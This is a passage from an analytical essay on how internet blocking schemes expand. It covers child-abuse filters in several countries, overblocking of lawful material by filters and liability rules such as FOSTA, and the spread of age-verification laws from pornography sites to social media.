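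The filter probably contributed less to later blocking in Denmark than in Britain, although the pattern looks similar. The Danish lists rest on court orders, which did not depend on the police scheme. Blocking was also cheap from the start, because every provider already runs a domain name system (DNS), the directory that translates a site's name into a numerical address, and can block a site by making the directory give customers a false answer. Danish providers therefore had no investment to reuse comparable to the million pounds' worth of equipment that made the next block much cheaper in Britain.

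Finland's filter blocked one of its critics, as opponents of secret lists had feared. In 2008 the police added the website of Matti Nikki, a campaigner who had published blocked addresses to show that many led to lawful pornography. The Supreme Administrative Court upheld the listing in 2013 because his page linked to the blocked sites. The police could therefore argue that they were still using the filter for its original purpose, although they had also blocked his evidence against it.

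The national filters also influenced EU policy. The European Parliament had unanimously rejected blocking in 2002 as ineffective and a threat to free expression. The Commission came to support blocking after 2006, and McIntyre argues that this was partly because the national systems seemed to prove that it worked. Two members of the expert panel that recommended blocking had helped introduce filters in their own countries. The Commission then proposed requiring every member state to block abuse images. The final directive of December 2011 required governments to have the images removed at source but left blocking optional, with safeguards, as Lievens, Demeyer and Dumortier explain in *Removing and Blocking Illegal Online Content*.

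### Australia and New Zealand

Australia's Labor Party promised a compulsory internet filter before the 2007 election. The media regulator already supplied makers of optional home filters with a secret list of prohibited web addresses, and in March 2009 WikiLeaks published what it said was this list. About half of the roughly 2,300 entries had nothing to do with child abuse. These included poker sites, ordinary pornography, Wikipedia pages and the site of a Queensland dentist. The minister, Stephen Conroy, denied that it was the regulator's list but admitted that the two overlapped.

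The leak is poor evidence that a list of abuse images had grown, though people still cite it as proof. The regulator's list had covered some adult material since the law behind it took effect in 2000, so ordinary pornography was within its original purpose, and the dentist's inclusion looks like a mistake. The danger was the government's plan to make an optional list compulsory. Conroy later narrowed the plan to material that Australia's censors had refused to classify, but that category still went well beyond abuse images and included some guides to euthanasia.

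The Australian government dropped the compulsory filter in November 2012. Instead, the federal police would ask all providers to block a short Interpol list of the worst abuse sites, as two of the largest had done since 2011. The requests relied on section 313 of the Telecommunications Act 1997, which requires providers to give government agencies reasonable help in enforcing the law.

Australia's section 313 was not limited to child abuse. In 2013 the corporate regulator used it against investment frauds and asked providers to block an IP address shared by about 1,200 sites, including the Melbourne Free University's. It then discovered that an earlier request had cut off about 250,000 sites, nearly all empty. Its staff had not known that one address could serve many websites. In 2015 a parliamentary inquiry recommended that agencies keep the power but follow guidelines, and copyright owners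 got their own blocking law the same year. Since November 2019 the media regulator has used section 313 against illegal gambling sites, and by 2025 it had blocked more than a thousand.

The mistaken blocks were overblocking, and the regulator reversed them. The spread to fraud and gambling is harder to classify, because section 313 was always a general power and blocking abuse images was just one use of it. Other agencies may have learned from the abuse-image scheme what they could ask for, but they didn't legally need the scheme in order to ask.

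New Zealand is the best example of a filter that stayed narrow. Its Department of Internal Affairs has run one since 2010. The department's *Digital Child Exploitation Filtering System Code of Practice* (2024) limits the filter to known websites with child sexual abuse material, and providers may decline to join. Its definition of that material does include text and drawings, which the British list leaves out. In 2024 the department added the Internet Watch Foundation's list, so the filter now covers far more sites, but its purpose is the same.

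The code includes several safeguards that Britain's filter lacked. Anyone who reaches a blocked page sees an explanation and can appeal anonymously. The department may not use the logs for investigations, and it deletes them after 30 days. A reference group that includes providers and human-rights organisations meets at least three times a year and publishes its minutes.

These rules may have helped keep New Zealand's filter narrow, though Parliament's decision against broader filtering probably mattered more. After a gunman murdered 51 people at two Christchurch mosques in March 2019 and broadcast the attack, several internet providers temporarily blocked sites that carried the video. They did this on their own initiative, outside the abuse-image filter. The government then proposed a power to create a filter for any "objectionable" material, a legal category that includes extreme violence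 and the promotion of terrorism. Several parties and internet groups objected, and Parliament removed the power before passing the rest of the bill in 2021.

### Russia and Turkey

Russia's parliament created a national register of banned websites in July 2012, and its sponsors presented it as protection for children. Officials could add sites containing child abuse images or information about drugs or suicide without going to court. Within eighteen months parliament had passed a copyright blocking law and allowed prosecutors to block calls for riots or unauthorised rallies. Prosecutors used this power in March 2014 to block opposition news sites and Alexei Navalny's blog. In 2022 the authorities blocked independent reporting on the invasion of Ukraine, along with Facebook, Instagram and Twitter, and in August 2025 they restricted calls on WhatsApp and Telegram.

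The register also soon harmed people who had broken no rule. In December 2012 the drug-control agency blocked a site of cannabis-themed stories by its IP address. Vladimir Kharitonov's site about electronic publishing shared that address, so it was blocked too. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in his favour in 2020. *Hybrid Regimes and the Right to Access the Internet* traces the line of judgments that includes this ruling back to a Turkish case about YouTube.

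In Turkey, concern about child abuse images helped Law 5651 through parliament in May 2007. From the start, the law covered eight kinds of offence, including obscenity, gambling and insults to the memory of Atatürk, the republic's founder. Turkish courts blocked all of YouTube for most of 2008 to 2010 because of a few videos about him. The European Court of Human Rights later held that the law did not authorise blocking a whole platform.

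Turkey later expanded the grounds for blocking. In 2014, after recordings that implicated ministers in corruption had spread online, parliament let officials order blocks over privacy before any court had considered them, and in 2015 it added national security and public order. Lenz, Volpert and colleagues (2026) describe in *Digital Control* how the methods also escalated. When Turkey blocked Twitter and YouTube through DNS in 2014, users switched to DNS servers run by Google and others. Turkish providers then advertised false routes that diverted traffic meant for those servers. In March 2025, after the arrest of Istanbul's mayor, the authorities slowed or cut access to several social networks.

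Lenz and colleagues compared 20 countries and found that democracies control content mainly through legal rules, while more restrictive states add propaganda and shutdowns. That suggests the type of government affects how blocking expands more than the kind of content blocked first. The Russian and Turkish governments had strong reasons to silence opponents with or without a child-protection law, and both countries' laws were broad from the start. Child protection looks much more like a pretext in Russia and Turkey than in Denmark or New Zealand. A pretext can still matter, though, because it lets a government build a blocking system before opponents of blocking have organised.

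### Whether other blocks would have come anyway

Austria, Greece, Iceland and Spain were the four countries in the 21-country comparison that had no scheme against abuse images in 2012. All four now block pirate sites, though they should have been slower to do so, or not done so at all, if such schemes were what led democracies to block these sites. The leading European ruling on the subject, which Savola examines in *Proportionality of Website Blocking*, came in 2014 from an Austrian dispute between film companies and the provider UPC. Germany also began blocking pirate sites after repealing its abuse-image law. Its providers and copyright owners set up a joint clearing house, which published its first blocking recommendation in February 2021 and has acted only on court orders since 2025.

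New Zealand has an abuse-image filter but no general system of copyright blocking. The comparison is crude, but it strongly suggests that copyright blocking does not depend on a child-protection filter. European copyright law and the persistence of film companies explain most copyright blocking. A filter may still make the first blocking order come sooner or cost less, as in Britain.

Governments have a separate reason to block gambling sites, which is to protect licensed operators and tax revenue. By 2021, 15 of the 27 EU states published lists of blocked gambling sites and seven had lists for copyright, by a count of the lists in Ververis and colleagues' survey. Ververis and colleagues suggest that gambling rules prompted internet providers to build filters in the early 2000s. This is doubtful for much of Europe, because most of the lists they date are from 2012 or later, but Italy did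 start blocking gambling sites in 2006, before its abuse-image filter was running.

Supporters of copyright blocking would add that a new use is not automatically an abuse. *A Decade After SOPA/PIPA, It's Time to Revisit Website Blocking* (2022), from the American technology think tank ITIF, argues that some online content does not deserve legal protection and that cries of "censorship" discourage people from considering website blocking on its merits. A court order against a pirate site, issued after a hearing, is different from a secret police list. Such an order counts as expansion only if it extends the child-protection measure, which the Newzbin2 order did and the Austrian orders did not.

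Once a country has a blocking system, adding to it is easy, largely regardless of what the system first blocked. When the EU banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik in March 2022, internet providers used the blocking arrangements they already had. Some showed customers the old notices, which wrongly said that the sites were blocked for copyright or gambling reasons.

### The rate of expansion

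Lists of bad examples are a poor basis for estimating how often blocking expanded. Campaigners and journalists write about the blocked dentist and the banned campaigner, but rarely about a filter that stays the same from year to year, as New Zealand's has. The seven countries above share some of this bias, since most are well known for something that happened there.

Secrecy biases the evidence the other way, because an unpublished list could grow for years without anyone outside noticing. Ververis and colleagues found blocked websites that were on no public list. For legal and ethical reasons, they did not look for lists of abuse images.

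Australia, Britain, Denmark, France and New Zealand all began with narrow blocking measures that took effect. Russia and Turkey should not count towards the rate of expansion, because neither began with a narrow measure, and nor should Germany, whose law never operated. In four of the five remaining countries, the authorities later blocked other material. On a stricter count the rate is two in five, because there is good evidence only for Britain and France that the child-protection measure itself was extended, either by using the filter on a new target or by amending the provision.

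Five cases are too few for a precise estimate. Even if they were a random sample, the usual 95 percent confidence interval would run from 28 to 99 percent for the loose count and from 5 to 85 percent for the strict one. The 21-country comparison is a useful check because its countries were not chosen for their scandals. Ten of its 19 blocking countries had gone beyond a single scheme within eight years, by 2012, and more have done so since. A reasonable guess is that most democracies with an abuse-image filter come to block something else within 15 years, and that perhaps a quarter to a half of them do so through the filter itself.

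## How filters and liability rules remove lawful material

In the British, French and Australian cases, somebody decided to block something new. Lawful pages can also disappear without any change in a law or its purpose. Filtering software makes mistakes, and when harmful pages are rare, even a small error rate means that many lawful pages are blocked. Companies that face punishment for what their users post may also delete lawful material as a precaution.

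### Why an accurate filter can block mostly lawful pages

Suppose that 1,000 out of 1,000,000 web pages are harmful and the rest are lawful, and that a filter blocks 99 percent of the harmful pages and 1 percent of the lawful ones. It blocks 990 harmful pages and 9,990 lawful ones, so 91 percent of the pages it blocks are lawful.

If p is the share of pages that are harmful, s the share of harmful pages that the filter catches, and f the share of lawful pages that it wrongly flags, then the share of blocked pages that are lawful is f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + sp]. The table applies the same filter to sets of a million pages with different values of p.

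| Harmful pages per million | Harmful pages blocked | Lawful pages blocked | Lawful share of what the filter blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 9,999 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 990 | 9,990 | 91% |
| 10,000 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |
| 100,000 | 99,000 | 9,000 | 8% |
| 500,000 | 495,000 | 5,000 | 1% |

Catching more of the harmful pages would hardly reduce the share of blocked pages that are lawful. If 1,000 pages per million are harmful, a filter that catches all of them but also flags 1 percent of lawful pages will block about ten lawful pages for each harmful one. Cutting its false alarm rate to 0.01 percent would bring the lawful share of blocked pages down to about 9 percent. The Internet Watch Foundation's list caused fewer errors than automatic filters partly because its analysts mostly judged pages that somebody had already reported, and harmful material is far more common among those than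 on the web as a whole.

The 91 percent figure can also mislead, because 99 out of 100 lawful pages in this example remain available. How much the blocked pages matter depends on what they contain. A filter aimed at pornography is unlikely to block a page about tractors, but it may well block one about contraception.

### Health pages in American schools and libraries

The Children's Internet Protection Act of 2000 made filters a condition of some federal funding for American schools and libraries. In *Does Pornography-Blocking Software Block Access to Health Information on the Internet?*, published two years later, Richardson, Resnick and colleagues tested seven filtering products at different settings. They imitated a teenager's searches, running 24 on health topics and six for pornography, then sorted the results by hand and tried to open them through the filters.

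At the loosest setting, meant to stop only pornography, the filters blocked an average of 87 percent of the pornographic sites and 1.4 percent of the health sites. At a middle setting they blocked 90 percent and 5 percent, and at the strictest 91 percent and 24 percent. In the sample of 516 pornographic sites and 2,467 health sites, moving from the loosest setting to the strictest would have blocked about 20 more pornographic sites and more than 550 more health sites. Results varied much less between products than between settings.

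Some topics had error rates well above the average of 1.4 percent. At the loosest setting, the filters blocked about 10 percent of the health sites that came up for terms such as "condoms", "safe sex" and "gay". The Advocate (2002) reported that at the strictest setting they blocked about half of the sites on sexual health, including a page on sexually transmitted diseases from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

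Both supporters and opponents of filters could use these results. The Kaiser Family Foundation's *See No Evil* (2002) concluded that filters could block pornography without much loss of health information, provided they weren't set to their most restrictive level. That is a fair reading, and it suggests that a careful librarian could fix the overblocking. But few seem to have done so. Only one of 20 school and library systems that the researchers polled used the loosest setting, according to California Healthline's *Internet Filters Often Block Sexual Health Information, Study Finds*.

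Some of the blocking at strict settings came from the filter companies' own categories rather than from software errors. EFF pointed out that a federal court had found that none of these categories matched the legal definitions of obscenity, child pornography or material harmful to minors. A school that wanted to obey the law had to choose among them anyway, so even a filter that worked perfectly could block material that Congress had never mentioned.

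### British filters and stale blocks

The household filters that British providers introduced under pressure from David Cameron blocked lawful material. Dunt lists Childline, the Samaritans, the domestic-violence charity Refuge and the gay-rights group Stonewall among the blocked sites. Those were presumably mistakes, but the filters also covered alcohol, smoking, "web forums" and "esoteric material", which seem to have been chosen deliberately. The filters still missed between 5 and 35 percent of the material they were supposed to stop.

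The Open Rights Group, a British digital-rights organisation, tested the household filters in 2014 and found that nearly a fifth of the 100,000 most popular websites were blocked by at least one provider. The finding shows how far the filters reached beyond pornography, the subject of Cameron's campaign. It is not an error rate, because the filters were meant to block much more than pornography and a site counted even if only one filter blocked it.

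Open Rights Group later tested the copyright blocks that followed the Newzbin2 order. Its *UK Internet Regulation* reports that in May 2018, 409 of about 1,075 blocked domains, or 38 percent, no longer had any legal basis for a block. Of these, 151 were for sale or parked, 180 did not work, and 78 hosted abuses such as click fraud. Only three or four had gone to legitimate new uses. Nearly all the blocks had been correct when providers imposed them, but nobody removed them afterwards. The group told providers about the errors, yet by October the rate had fallen only to 32 percent. The slow response is worrying for owners of working sites, although blocking a dead domain harms no reader.

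### Whether home filters protected teenagers

A filter that blocks some useful pages may still be worth having if it spares children from pornography. In *Internet Filtering and Adolescent Exposure to Online Sexual Material*, Andrew Przybylski and Victoria Nash of the Oxford Internet Institute looked for that benefit in two surveys. The first used data from 2010 on 13,176 children aged 11 to 16 and their parents in 25 European countries. In homes without filters, 23 percent of the children had seen sexual images online in the past year, against 16 percent in homes with them. Taken at face value, this means that about 15 households had to use a filter for one child to avoid such images. The number ranged from 17 for nudity to 77 for violent pornography when particular kinds of image were considered separately. Przybylski and Nash had decided that any number above ten meant the effect was too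 weak to matter in practice.

Even this modest estimate is probably too high. Parents of 11-year-olds were twice as likely to use filters as parents of 16-year-olds, and 11-year-olds were far less likely to have seen sexual images anyway. If the age groups were equal in size and filters had no effect, this age difference alone would produce about three of the seven percentage points.

The second survey covered 1,004 British 14- and 15-year-olds, and the researchers registered their analysis in advance. This time 39 percent had seen sexual images in the past six months, both in homes with filters and in homes without them. In the filtered homes 14 percent had seen violent pornography, against 7 percent in the others. It's hard to see how a filter could cause that, and some parents may have installed one after discovering what their child was watching.

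Przybylski and Nash's results make a large benefit from filters unlikely, but their conclusion that filters were "entirely ineffective" goes too far. By a standard calculation, their British figures are consistent with a reduction of up to six percentage points, and filters were not assigned at random in either survey. The results are also weak evidence about younger children, who are more likely to come across pornography by accident than to look for it.

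These measurements are out of date because the web and the software have both changed, and recent technical tests are hard to find. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank that supports age verification, commissioned a survey in January 2025 of 1,001 parents who used filters. *Parents' Survey* (Tutor, 2025) reports that 17 percent said their children had stumbled on pornography with the filter running, and 18 percent said their children could switch it off or get round it. Majorities also said that filters blocked legitimate information about medical treatment, healthy relationships, and drugs and alcohol.

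The survey recorded what parents believed and had no comparison group without filters. It also reported that 16 percent of four-to-six-year-olds could get around the software, so some parents were perhaps answering carelessly or thinking of an older child. Forty-two percent of parents answered that filters work "most of the time", but Tutor counts them among the 48 percent described as admitting that filters work "rarely or only some of the time". The complaints about overblocking are more persuasive because they come from people who chose to use a filter and resemble what the tests found in 2002.

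### Why companies delete more than the law requires

Liability can also give a company a commercial reason to delete lawful posts. Suppose a website earns $5 from each classified advertisement and pays a $50,000 penalty for each illegal one it leaves up. If it wrongly deletes a lawful advertisement, it loses only $5. When the chance that an advertisement is illegal is p, leaving it up is worth $5 − $50,000p on average. The website therefore does better to delete any advertisement with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being illegal, even though 9,999 in 10,000 advertisements at that threshold are lawful.

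The company could pay somebody to check each advertisement, but if a check costs $6, it loses money on every one, and closing the whole section is cheapest. The loss then falls mostly on the people who wanted to place or read the lawful advertisements. A second penalty of $500 for each lawful advertisement deleted would raise the threshold for removal from one in 10,000 to one in 100.

By the same reasoning, a company with no liability removes too little, because it still earns its $5 from an advertisement that does terrible harm to somebody else. A legislature that tries to prevent either too much or too little removal can easily cause the other.

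Companies are sometimes less timid than this model implies. Under European law, a platform may lose its legal protection if it leaves a post up after receiving a detailed notice that the post is illegal. British counter-terrorism police have sent huge numbers of these notices, yet platforms told the Open Rights Group that they declined 20 or 30 percent of them. A small forum might delete whatever the police mention, because it lacks the lawyers a large company can use to contest a notice.

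### What FOSTA changed

Since 1996, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act has shielded American websites from most liability for what their users post. Backpage provided the strongest argument for narrowing that protection. By 2015, the classified-advertising site dominated the online market for commercial sex, with revenue of $135 million a year.

*Internet Governance Through Site Shutdowns* (Zeng, Smith and Danaher, 2022) sets out the evidence against Backpage. Public reports of suspected child sex trafficking to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children rose by 846 percent between 2010 and 2014, and three quarters of them concerned advertisements on Backpage. A Senate investigation found that the site had knowingly hosted advertisements for trafficked people, and that customers had submitted texts with words such as "lolita" and "amber alert". The rise in reports may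 not reflect a rise in trafficking, especially as many advertisers had moved to Backpage after its rival Craigslist closed its adult section in 2010. Even so, the evidence that Backpage profited from the sale of children was strong.

Congress responded with the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act, known as FOSTA, which passed 388 to 25 in the House and 97 to 2 in the Senate, KQED reported. It withdrew immunity from sites that knowingly assist, facilitate or support sex trafficking, and gave victims and state authorities new ways to pursue them. It also made it a federal crime to run a website with intent to promote or facilitate prostitution. The maximum sentence is 25 years if the site promotes the prostitution of five or more people or recklessly contributes to trafficking. Sponsors justified the law largely by citing trafficked children, but the new crime also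 covers sites that advertise consenting adults.

### The closures

Craigslist took down its American personal ads on March 23, 2018, two days after the Senate passed the bill and before President Trump signed it. In a notice quoted by The Washington Times (2018), the company wrote that "any tool or service can be misused" and that it could not take the risk "without jeopardizing all our other services". This reasoning is almost exactly the calculation in the model. Craigslist kept its personal ads open in other countries.

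It is uncertain how much lawful material went with them, and nobody seems to have counted the people who used the personals only to look for a date. Zeng and colleagues describe the section as dominated by advertisements for commercial sex, while Fortune (2018) mentions that the personals had a cult following.

In the same week, Reddit banned forums where users arranged paid sex. It also banned trading in firearms, alcohol and other drugs, which FOSTA does not mention. Reddit may have already wanted to make the second ban. If FOSTA did prompt it, the law led Reddit to restrict more content than any legislator had voted for.

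Supporters saw the closures as proof of success. C-Fam, a conservative Catholic campaign group, passed on a list from the office of Ann Wagner, the bill's House sponsor. It included the escort site Cityvibe and the American advertising boards of a site where men reviewed prostitutes. In *Craigslist and Reddit finally get out of the Sex Trade*, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation celebrated that the sites were "doing this on their own!" Critics largely agreed about what had caused the closures but drew a different lesson. Albert, Brundige and Lee (2021), in *FOSTA in Legal Context*, a guide first written for a sex workers' collective, found that companies' responses to the law went far beyond its direct legal effects.

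Other closures were voluntary, but the Justice Department seized Backpage on April 6, five days before FOSTA became law. It prosecuted the site's owners under older statutes, which was possible because Section 230 had never protected anyone from federal criminal charges.

### Prosecutions and trafficking

Supporters had promised that the law would help the police, according to Roll Call's *Advocates for sex workers vindicated in Section 230 debate* (2021). *Sex Trafficking* (2021), a report Congress requested from its auditor, the Government Accountability Office, found that federal prosecutors had used the aggravated form of the new crime, which carries a maximum sentence of 25 years, once in almost three years. An earlier case under the basic offence had ended in acquittal on that charge. No victim had received damages or restitution under the new provisions.

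Justice Department officials told GAO that the law was new, that it could not apply to earlier conduct, and that racketeering and money laundering charges already worked well. Gretta Goodwin, the official responsible for the report, told Filter's *Federal Watchdog* that it might be premature to call the law of little use. Her caution was reasonable in 2021, but the availability of other charges also suggests that prosecutors did not badly need a new one.

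GAO also found that investigations had become harder. Many sites had moved their servers abroad, and the FBI said in a 2019 document that its ability to find victims and traffickers had fallen significantly after Backpage closed. Backpage had generally answered legal requests for information, whereas foreign sites might take months or years. GAO warned that nobody could separate the effects of FOSTA from those of the Backpage seizure, since they came five days apart. The FBI attributed the decline to the loss of Backpage, which would have happened without FOSTA.

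Zeng and colleagues tracked advertisements on 14 sites and found that the total dropped sharply in April 2018 but returned to nearly its old level within six months. Offshore sites accounted for about three quarters of the growth on the surviving sites.

### Sex workers' safety

Opponents had warned that closing the sites would lead to deaths, because sex workers used them to screen clients and avoid working on the street. They could cite research by Cunningham and colleagues that linked the arrival of Craigslist's erotic listings to a 10 to 17 percent fall in killings of women.

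Zeng and colleagues compared 153 American cities to see whether the closures had reversed this. All of them lost Backpage and the Craigslist personals at about the same time, but some had used the sites much more than others. If the closures made women less safe, violence should have risen most in the cities that had used the sites most. The study found no such pattern in killings of women or in reported rapes. It also found no effect on prostitution arrests or recorded trafficking cases, so its results support neither the critics of the closures nor their supporters.

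The method would miss any effect that was equally strong everywhere. The data on killings and rapes covered the whole population, so harm to a small group could go undetected. The figures also stopped at the end of 2018.

Hacking//Hustling, the collective for which Albert and colleagues wrote, surveyed 98 sex workers who worked online and 38 who worked mainly on the street. According to French's *Study*, the online group reported damage to their income, safety and health, and about a third of those surveyed said that violence from clients had increased. The Daily Dot noted that most of the street group reported no direct effect on their work or safety. This fits poorly with the argument in Jones's *FOSTA* (2022) that the law hurt the most marginal sex workers most, although street work is only one kind of disadvantage. The survey was small and its organisers opposed the law, so it is better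 evidence that some people were harmed than of how many were.

Opponents of the law were right that street work is more dangerous. *The illegal market for sex in the United States* (Shah, 2026) cites an English survey in which 44 percent of outdoor sex workers reported violence from a client, compared with 18 percent of indoor workers. But online advertising recovered quickly, which suggests that most people who lost Backpage found another website, so fewer of them probably ended up on the street than opponents had feared.

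## How age checks moved from pornography sites to general services

An age check can seem preferable to deleting lawful material for everyone, because it blocks only children. But a website cannot tell who is a child without also checking its adult visitors, and the available methods vary widely in what they reveal about visitors and how often they fail.

### How a website can establish an age

The strictest method is a document check. A visitor photographs a passport or driving licence and often adds a selfie, so that software can compare the two faces. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026) rates this method as highly reliable. But the company doing the check sees a name, a photograph and an exact date of birth when it only needs to know whether the visitor is old enough, and people without documents cannot pass. A bank or mobile operator that already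 knows a customer's age can vouch for it instead. The customer then doesn't have to send a document to an unfamiliar company, but the bank may learn which site the customer was trying to open.

Facial estimation needs no document, because software guesses the visitor's age from a camera image. According to Lueks and colleagues, the American standards agency NIST found in 2024 that even the best programs missed teenagers' ages by three to five years on average. Yoti, which sells such software, reports a 99 percent success rate with 13- to 17-year-olds in laboratory conditions. Both figures can be right, because success depends on the age threshold. Software with an average error of four years can easily take a 15-year-old for 18, but seldom for 25. Some programs are also less accurate for women and people of colour, and teenagers have fooled some with pictures of older people.

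With age inference, a platform uses an account's posts, viewing habits and friends to predict whether its owner is a child. Users don't have to do anything, and the platform may notice if a child takes over an adult's account. It is also the method people like least. In an Australian survey, 16 percent of adults were comfortable with it, compared with 38 percent for a face or voice scan and two thirds for showing an ID card. Inference also gives companies a reason to collect more data, and Ofcom's *Use of Age Assurance Report 2026* (2026) points out that it can identify a child only after the child has joined and used the service for a while.

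A phone or computer can also handle the age check. The operating system establishes the age once, perhaps from a parent who enters it while setting up a child's phone, and then sends an age signal to each site or app. Websites never see a document, but they have to rely on the device's signal. Lueks and colleagues also worry that strict rules for devices would endanger open-source operating systems, which anyone can modify.

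Cryptographic proofs reveal less about the user than any other kind of age check. A bank or government office checks a person's age once and puts a digital credential on their phone. When a site requests proof of age, the phone produces a mathematical proof that the owner is over 18, without revealing their name or birth date. In the best designs, the issuer cannot learn where the owner uses the credential, and a site cannot use the proofs to recognise a returning visitor. A simpler version uses batches of single-use vouchers with serial numbers, but it is less private because the issuer and a site could compare serial numbers to work out who had visited.

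Better cryptography cannot stop an adult from passing the check and then handing a child the phone. A site can make this harder by repeating the check at every visit, but the checking company then typically learns about each visit. Storing the result on the phone instead improves the adult's privacy, but a child who borrows an adult's proof once can keep using it.

### What a rule for minors costs adults

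A hypothetical social network has 90 million adult users and 10 million users under 16, and its age check misjudges 5 percent of each group. The check lets 500,000 children stay and turns away 14 million people, of whom 4.5 million, or 32 percent, are adults. If nine in ten of those adults then prove their age with a document, 450,000 remain locked out. The other 85.5 million adults pass the check, but each has had to show their face or a document, or let the company study their behaviour.

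Age-estimation software mostly misjudges people close to the age limit. Shops have the same difficulty when selling alcohol, so many ask for identification from anyone who looks under 25. Ofcom recommends a similar "challenge age" for websites that use face scans. Raising that age lets fewer children through but sends more young adults to a second check.

Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) found that 32 services completed more than 69 million checks in Britain between July and December 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months. On an average service, 57.8 percent of the people who completed a check were classed as adults or as older than the challenge age. The rest included children and adults who looked young. Ofcom could not tell how many of them passed on a later attempt, so the number of adults turned away is unknown.

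### From pornography to app stores

| Date | Place | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Germany | Law requires strict age checks for pornography |
| April 2017 | Britain | Parliament requires age checks on commercial pornography sites |
| October 2019 | Britain | Government drops the scheme before it starts |
| January 2023 | Louisiana | First American law of the current wave takes effect |
| March 2023 | Utah | Governor signs one law on pornography sites and another on social media |
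| March 2025 | Utah | First American law on age checks by app stores |
| July 2025 | Britain | Online Safety Act checks begin for pornography and some other material |
| October 2025 | California | Governor signs a law requiring operating systems to ask for users' ages |
| December 2025 | Australia | Minimum age of 16 for social media takes effect |
| March 2026 | Australia | Industry codes require age checks for pornography |
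| December 2026 | Britain | Government lays regulations for a minimum age of 16 on social media |

Britain's first attempt at age checks, in the Digital Economy Act 2017, covered only commercial pornography. The regulations exempted sites where pornography made up less than a third of the content, which would have left out most social networks. The government postponed the start several times, once because it had failed to notify the European Commission of the rules. In October 2019 it dropped the scheme, as critics had wanted, in favour of a much wider law on online harms, which it said would meet the same aim more coherently.

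That replacement, the Online Safety Act 2023, has no one-third threshold. Since July 2025, it has required some services that let users share material to use a "highly effective" age check to keep children away from pornography and content promoting suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. The requirement applies to services that are likely to attract children and do not prohibit such content, including general services such as Reddit. This duty was in the act from the beginning. The act did not require any service to set a minimum age.

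American states also began with pornography. *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (Liu and Scheffler, 2026) lists 25 of their laws, of which six had taken effect by the end of 2023, nine took effect in 2024 and ten in 2025. Liu and Scheffler found that 16 explicitly accept government identity documents and 18 allow any "reasonable commercial method". All but Virginia's contain some privacy rule, most often a ban on keeping personal data after the check. Liu and Scheffler treat the choice of method as a trade-off between catching minors, protecting data, and convenience for businesses and customers. A law that names identity documents does well at catching minors but badly at protecting data.

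Most of the state laws apply only to sites where at least about a third of the content is harmful to minors. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026), a study of Google and Reddit, checked whether the laws could have affected its data and concluded that they did not apply to Reddit. But the Wyoming and South Dakota laws that took effect in July 2025 have no threshold, so they can cover a general site with a small amount of such material. The social network Bluesky began checking ages in both states that year.

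Separate laws covered social media, app stores and devices. Texas passed an app-store law two months after Utah did, and the law was challenged in court before it took effect. California's law requires the operating system to ask for an age when someone sets up an account, but it does not require a document. It applies to far more people than any pornography law and requires much less from each person.

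Australia passed a law in November 2024 setting a minimum age of 16 for social media. The government had promised to exempt YouTube but changed its mind in July 2025, five months before the rule took effect. France, Portugal, Austria and Denmark were planning their own age limits in 2026.

### Britain's rule for under-16s

The British government announced a similar ban in June 2026 and laid the first regulations before Parliament on December 8. From May 26, 2027, under-16s may not hold accounts on platforms that show users one another's posts and have either an infinite feed or "persuasive features" such as likes and recommendation algorithms. Messaging apps and educational services are exempt. The government expects the ban to cover YouTube, X, Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, Reddit, Discord and Pinterest, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Childhood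 first* (2026). Ofcom will publish the final list in May.

A platform can also escape the ban by replacing its infinite feed and the other listed features with simpler ones, as Self (2026) explains in *Under-16s to face social media ban from May 2027*. Nobody then has to prove their age to use it. Few other laws in this history let a company comply without burdening adults. I doubt any large platform will choose this option, because those features keep people looking at advertisements.

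Many adults will not face a new check, according to the department's *Fact sheet* (2026). They can rely on an account more than 16 years old, a linked credit card, an email address that has passed an age check elsewhere, or an earlier check under the Online Safety Act. The account-age exemption cannot apply on Snapchat or TikTok, because neither existed 16 years before the ban begins. Stanciuc reported in *UK social media ban* (2026) that many adults would still have to verify their age.

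Ofcom's *Rapid assessment of highly effective age assurance at 16* (2026) looked at how to enforce the lower age limit of 16. According to *Ofcom names four age checks for UK under-16 ban* (2026), it accepts four methods (photo identification, digital identity services, bank information and facial estimation), compared with seven for checks at 18. Facial estimation is weak at this age, with false positive rates of 25 to 73 percent among age groups under 16 in trial data cited by the law firm Orrick's *The UK's Under-16 Social Media Ban* (2026). This means the software passed many children as old enough. A high challenge age would catch more of them, but it would also send many 16- and 17-year-olds to a document check, and about 150,000 people of that age have neither a passport nor a driving licence.

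More rules, due by May 2027, will restrict livestreaming and contact with strangers for under-16s on other services, including games, and set default overnight curfews for 16- and 17-year-olds. The government has not decided what to do about virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a device appear to be in another country. The House of Lords voted in January 2026 to stop companies from offering them to children, and TechRadar asked in *Three years after the Online Safety Act* whether the ban could put VPNs "back in the firing line".

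### Where the visitors went

Pornhub, the largest pornography site, responded to most of the American state laws by blocking every visitor from the state, including adults. Its main competitors, XVideos and XNXX, kept operating without age checks. This gave researchers a natural experiment, although it measures the effect of a block more than the effect of a working age check.

Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026), in *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, used Google search data and registered their analysis in advance. For each state with an age-verification law, they combined data from states without one to match its earlier search trends, then compared the two after the law. Three months on, searches for the main compliant site had fallen by 51 percent, while searches for its largest noncompliant rival had risen by 48.1 percent and those for VPNs by 23.6 percent. These percentages have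 different bases, so the increases did not necessarily offset the decrease, and the study suggests that total consumption probably fell. The data do not show whether the people searching were minors or adults.

Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, measured the decrease directly, using browsing records from a panel of about 550,000 American internet users. Of every 100 hours spent on the top pornography sites before the restrictions, about 50 were on sites that never restricted access. Another 30 continued through VPNs, 10 moved to noncompliant sites, and 10 were no longer spent on pornography. Viewing fell by a tenth overall and by about 40 percent on the sites that restricted access.

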